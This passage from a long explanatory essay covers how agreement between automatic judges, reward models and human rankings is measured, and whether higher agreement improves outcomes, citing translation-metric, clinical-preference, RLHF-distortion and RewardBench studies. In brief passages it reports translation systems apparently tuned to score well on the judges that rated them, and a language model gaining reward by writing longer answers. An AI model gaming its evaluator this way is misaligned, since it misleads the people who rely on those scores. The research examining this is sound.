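This is the cosine formula from the defence of tau-b, with the sizes of the differences in place of 1, 0 and −1. It compares only translations of the same text, so the source-only scorer gets zero. Undefined results are rare because the formula uses all the texts at once, and Dilanni and Deutsch count any that remain as zero.

On the English–German data for 2024, the translation-only sentinel came 16th of 26 scorers under the new measure and sixth under tie-aware accuracy. To see why, Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial scorers that each detected one type of translation error perfectly and ignored the rest. These scorers' results under the new measure correlated more with how severe annotators considered each type of error (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for tie-aware accuracy), while their results under tie-aware accuracy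 correlated more with how common each type was (0.66, against 0.40 for the new measure). A scorer that catches many minor style errors can therefore do well on tie-aware accuracy while missing the errors annotators consider most severe.

They also point out that their measure ranks two other rounds of human judgments first and second on English–German data from 2023, while tie-aware accuracy ranks them fifth and eighth. This is weaker support, because it assumes that people judge better than the automatic scorers. We can't use a measure chosen on that basis to test whether scorers have caught up with people.

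The new measure brings back the bias toward scorers that break ties, which Deutsch and colleagues set out to remove. In their six-translation example, the scorer with one pair wrong gets 15/21, or 0.71, and the scorer that breaks every tie gets 0.83. The first scorer loses more for its mistake on the two best translations than the second loses for inventing differences among the four equal ones.

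Its main weakness is sensitivity to extreme values. Suppose people score nine translations from 91 to 99 and give 0 to a tenth that is in the wrong language. A scorer that gives 0 to the tenth and 1 to all the others gets more than 0.99 on this measure, although it orders only 9 of the 45 pairs and has a tie-aware accuracy of 0.20. Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge this weakness and suggest capping extreme scores. They consider random noise the bigger problem in practice, and noise affected their measure less than it affected tie-aware accuracy.

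Lavie and colleagues, who include Deutsch, kept ranking-based measures for the 2025 task. They object to linear correlation in general because outliers can distort it and because it assumes a constant slope between the two sets of scores. *PEAR* (2026) describes a scorer that directly predicts the difference between two translations. It uses the new approach, a correlation of pairwise differences, to check how closely that scorer resembles others.

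Whether to use this measure for preference rankings depends on whether the sizes of the differences between items mean anything. A person who ranks drafts A | B, C | D hasn't said how much better A is than B, so there are no differences to correlate. If people rate the drafts out of 100, the measure is worth reporting alongside tie-aware accuracy.

### Bad systems to run on purpose

Anyone planning to report an agreement score can run the same kind of test in an afternoon, because the systems in the table need no training. A result like the one in the last column means the measure or the data needs to be checked.

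| Bad system | How to make it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| All tied | Give every draft the same score | It beats real models, or its prompts vanish from the average |
| Random | Give each draft a random number, and repeat many times | Its average is close to the real models' scores |
| Length only | Score each draft by its number of words, then by the reverse | Either version comes close to the real models |
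| Prompt only | Give every draft the average human rating for its prompt | It scores higher than the all-tied system |
| Rounded | Round a real model's scores to a few values | It beats the original |
| Noisy | Add tiny random numbers to a real model's coarse scores | It beats the original |
| Disasters only | Give broken drafts 0 and all others 1 | It comes close to a perfect score |

The bad systems must go through the same steps as the real ones, including any tie threshold, repair rule or exclusion of invalid answers. A tie threshold can raise a random scorer's accuracy well above the usual chance level, as the 2023 random baseline showed.

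The random system needs to be run many times on a full set of prompts, because one ranking of four drafts can't show that a model has learned anything. In the running example, the model's order BACD has a tie-aware accuracy of 0.67 against A | B, C | D. Six of the 24 possible orders without ties score at least as high, so a random order would match or beat the model a quarter of the time.

The length-only result needs more careful interpretation than the others because people may really prefer longer drafts. If they do, a model that favours longer drafts is right to do so, and the measure isn't at fault. The test shows how much a system can agree with people without reading the drafts. If a real model does only slightly better, we can compare it with the length-only system again on pairs of drafts with similar lengths, where counting words helps little.

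The remedy depends on which bad system does well. For the all-tied system, the remedy is to report its score next to the models' scores, or to rescale the measure so that this system gets zero. If rounding helps, the remedy is to compare all the models on the same prompts. If the prompt-only system gains from pooling, the remedy is to group by prompt. If noise helps, the models' scales are too coarse for a fair comparison, and asking the models for finer scores or explicit ties is better than adjusting the results.

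The drafts being judged can also distort a comparison. Some translation systems in the 2025 task had probably been trained to score well on the automatic scorers that judged them. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems, COMET-22's agreement with people on whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and the translation-only sentinel's rose from 0.572 to 0.684, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. If a developer has tuned some of the drafts to score well with a particular judge, that judge's agreement with people should be measured again without those drafts.

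## Whether higher agreement leads to better outcomes

Even a measure that resists gaming shows only how closely a model's ranking matches a person's. Most people who use such scores want things like safer answers, better choices or a better-trained model. Higher agreement often helps with these, but sometimes it makes no difference, and in a few cases it does harm.

### Rankings leave out the stakes

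Suppose someone with chest pain asks an assistant for advice, and a doctor ranks four draft answers from best to worst as A, B, C, D. A and B are nearly identical good answers, C is less detailed, and D tells the person to wait until Monday. Their values to the patient are 10, 9.9, 8 and −90.

An assistant drafts two of these answers at random and sends the one it ranks higher. The table shows how much value it loses on average, compared with an assistant that uses the doctor's ranking.

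| Model's order | Tau | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| BACD | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| ABDC | 0.67 | 16.3 |
| CBAD | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The first two models each reverse one pair, so they have the same tau, but the second does nearly a thousand times as much damage. The third has a tau of zero and is still far safer than the second, because it always ranks the dangerous answer last. Giving more weight to the top places makes the problem worse, because ABDC then scores higher than BACD. Item weights can help if someone knows in advance which answers are dangerous. Even a model at the noise ceiling may make its few real errors on the pairs that matter most.

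### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Preferred, Not Safer* that a preference ranking is a poor guide to safety on medical questions. Over 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blind choices between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. An earlier version, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 choices.

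Clinicians most preferred GPT-OSS 120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Their second choice, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and their second-to-last choice, Llama 3.3 70B, failed in 6.8%. The correlation between preference and failure rate is about −0.06 across the 12 models in the results table, but one of the paper's figures gives −0.61.

These figures can't show that the clinicians' favourite is more dangerous than the runner-up, because the models answered different cases and difficulty varied between specialties. In reading heart traces (ECGs), 90% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 4% in reproductive health. The exact rates are also doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, both higher than the rate for any of the 12 models.

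A better test uses the 5,162 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both for harmlessness:

| The answer the clinician chose was | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rated safer than the other | 54% |
| Rated equally safe | 42% |
| Rated less safe | 4% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two rows together and conclude that 46% of choices carry no positive safety signal, but in most of these the clinician rated both answers equally safe. When the clinician rated one answer safer, they chose it 93% of the time, so their preferences were a good guide to which answer they considered safer. The true link between preference and safety may be weaker, because a clinician who likes an answer overall may also rate it as safer.

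Preference votes don't show whether the preferred answer is safe, because a clinician comparing two dangerous answers still has to choose one. A model could match every clinician's choice and still rank a harmful answer first when all the available answers are harmful. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. This affects at most about 6% of the votes with paired ratings, and it doesn't help when both answers are unsafe. They also recommend reporting failure rates separately, which addresses the problem directly.

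They also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than the harmlessness and accuracy ratings did, scoring 0.59 against 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no predictive value. All the features together scored only 0.73, so the two groups must largely overlap. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can make an answer dangerous.

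The choice of target preferences also affects which model scores highest. In a 2024 study of medical triage, Isaac Kohane found that small changes to the target preferences changed the ranking of the language models he was comparing. Those models are now out of date, but the same can happen whenever models have similar scores. If the target changes from ABCD to BACD, a model that returns ABCD falls from a tau of 1.00 to 0.67, and a model that returns BACD rises from 0.67 to 1.00.

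### When a less faithful list helps more

An assistant often only narrows down the options, and a person makes the final choice. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove that in this setting a shortlist that agrees less with the person's preferences can serve them better.

In one example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best. Choosing alone, she takes the best route 90% of the time. If a map app shows her only routes 1 and 3, she always takes route 1, because she never confuses those two.

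The general result rests on several assumptions:

- The algorithm ranks the items, perhaps with some random error, and shows the person a fixed number from the top.
- The person sees a noisy version of their own true ranking and picks whichever of the displayed items looks best.
- The noise makes a ranking less likely when it puts a pair in the wrong order, and it treats all items alike. The Mallows model meets both conditions.
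- Only the person's true favourite has any value to them.

Under these assumptions, the most helpful ranking for the algorithm to aim at puts the person's favourite first and reverses the person's order for everything else. The least helpful ranking puts the favourite last and keeps the others in the person's order.

We can check whether higher agreement leads to better outcomes using four drafts and a person whose true preference order is ABCD. The noise in the person's ranking follows a Mallows model with a dispersion of ½. The algorithm makes no random errors and shows the person its top two drafts.

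| Algorithm's order | Drafts shown | Tau with the person's order | Chance that the person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | – | 53% |
| ABCD | A and B | 1.00 | 67% |
| ADCB | A and D | 0.00 | 84% |

The person often confuses draft A with B but rarely with D, so D is the better draft to show alongside A. The most helpful order is therefore A, D, C, B. Its Kendall's tau with the order A, B, C, D is zero, the same as an unrelated ranking would have on average. With ten drafts, putting the best first and reversing the rest would give a tau of −0.60.

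This result depends largely on the assumption that only the favourite has value. If the four drafts are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the person gets an average of 9.7 when choosing between A and B, and 8.4 when choosing between A and D. The faithful list is then better, because mistaking B for A hardly matters. Song and colleagues prove that moving the favourite down the algorithm's ranking always makes the outcome worse. Reversing two other items makes it worse if both are nearly as good as the favourite, or if the person is very unreliable. Reversing them makes it better if one item is worth far more than both of them, the person is fairly accurate, and the two are far enough apart in the person's ranking.

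The algorithm also has to know each person's favourite, which is hard when one list serves many people. Song and colleagues show that the list with the highest average benefit can leave some people worse off than if they had chosen alone. They also show that adding a little randomness to the list can sometimes prevent this.

These mathematical results, supported by simulations, show that agreement and usefulness can diverge, but not how often they do. For an assistant that produces shortlists, it makes sense to measure rank agreement along with how often the list includes the person's favourite and how often the person chooses it.

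### The welfare lost by training on choices

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose 43% of users get a lot from answer A (a utility of 1) and nothing from B, while the other 57% get a little from B (0.4) and nothing from A. If people choose fairly reliably, B wins 50.5% of the comparisons. A model that ranks B first agrees with the majority, but A has the higher average utility (0.43, compared with 0.23 for B).

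Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this kind of loss can be. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could give users to the average utility they get from the method's policy. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that person's own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. A number β ("beta"), which is 5 in the example above, sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When β is very high, a slight preference produces the same choices as a strong one, so comparisons give almost no information about how strong a preference is.

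The bounds cover three methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to everybody's choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score well on it. DPO, the form of preference tuning described earlier, is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that people prefer to any other allowed mix at least half the time, on average, and does not use a reward model. The table gives the distortion for large β and unlimited data.

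| Method | Free to choose any answers | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one choice per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact value for the last row is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, however much data the developers collect.

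The exponential figure for RLHF is the alarming one, because developers nearly always keep the trained model close to the original. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) derives it from constructed cases in which the data mostly compare answers the trained model could give with answers the original model would seldom write, and rarely compare the answers the trained model could give with each other.

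In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss results from the mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the original model writes. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B measures the mismatch. B is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets, so an answer that is ten times as common in one set as in the other gives a B of at least 2.3. When the frequencies match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users have different preferences.

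The reply is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons between their own model's answers, but less so for those who reuse an old dataset of other models' answers. Both papers concern worst cases, though, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the loss directly, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one choice per person for training and kept other ratings to calculate utility. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28, which means the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that uses group membership to give people different mixes reduced this to 1.08. A chatbot has far more than four possible answers, but the result suggests that giving everyone the same mix can cause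 much of the loss.

Asking each person for a second comparison can also help. With only one choice per person, researchers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

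### Do more accurate reward models train better systems?

Early evidence suggested that the reward models that best predict human choices do not necessarily produce the best language models, so agreement with those choices may not be the main thing that matters in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used test, were associated with worse results after training.

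*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

Another 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. The score for these prompts combines two checks. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.4 and brown 3.0. The spread among the correct colours is 0.6 and the gap down to brown is 1.4, so the model passes both checks. If the scores were 9.0, 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5, it would pass only the first, because the spread would be 5.0 and the gap only 0.5.

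This method is useful for scoring ties because a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. It needs no tie threshold, since the wrong answers set the scale. But because it requires wrong answers, it can't be applied directly to a person's ranking of five acceptable drafts. The reward model with the best overall score got 81 on these prompts, while two others got more than 90, so a model that is good at finding the right answer doesn't necessarily give equally good answers similar scores.

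Malik and colleagues then compared the test scores with how well the reward models performed in two uses. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between the test score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

For the second use, RLHF, Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models. Very low test scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained language models of similar quality. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even closely related ones. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct were poor at training a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts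 from those used in RLHF. Some of the highest-scoring reward models didn't improve the language model at all. They therefore advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model as it is.

The difference between the two uses makes sense because only RLHF changes the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only chooses among the language model's answers. In RLHF, the language model learns from the scores and starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives this shift as the reason that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee good behaviour after training.

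Later studies have found the same gap. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable test scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same language model under the same conditions. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This shows that such failures can occur even when reward models have similar test scores, but a single pair can't show how common they are.

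*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better scores on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable and the results were better.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a further explanation, which is that some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few even help. In a simplified version of RLHF, an answer gains ground at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is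 −0.44, so the two rates are:

- best answer: 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014
- mediocre answer: 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372

The mediocre answer's probability grows 26 times as fast. It soon takes up almost all the probability, and training can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer becomes less likely, and training moves to the best answer without stalling. This reward model agrees less with people's preferences but trains the language model faster.

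The proof assumes a single prompt and unrelated answers. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the first may not interfere with learning the second. But Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model that had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easier one.

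They also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. They then tried a harm-aware version of accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the average for the language model's own answers. This usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

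These experiments used another reward model in place of human preferences, and the largest language model had 3 billion parameters. The weak correlations may therefore not hold for human judgments or for the largest current systems. Until someone tests that, a developer choosing between two reward models with similar accuracy would do better to run a short training trial with each and have people compare the resulting answers.
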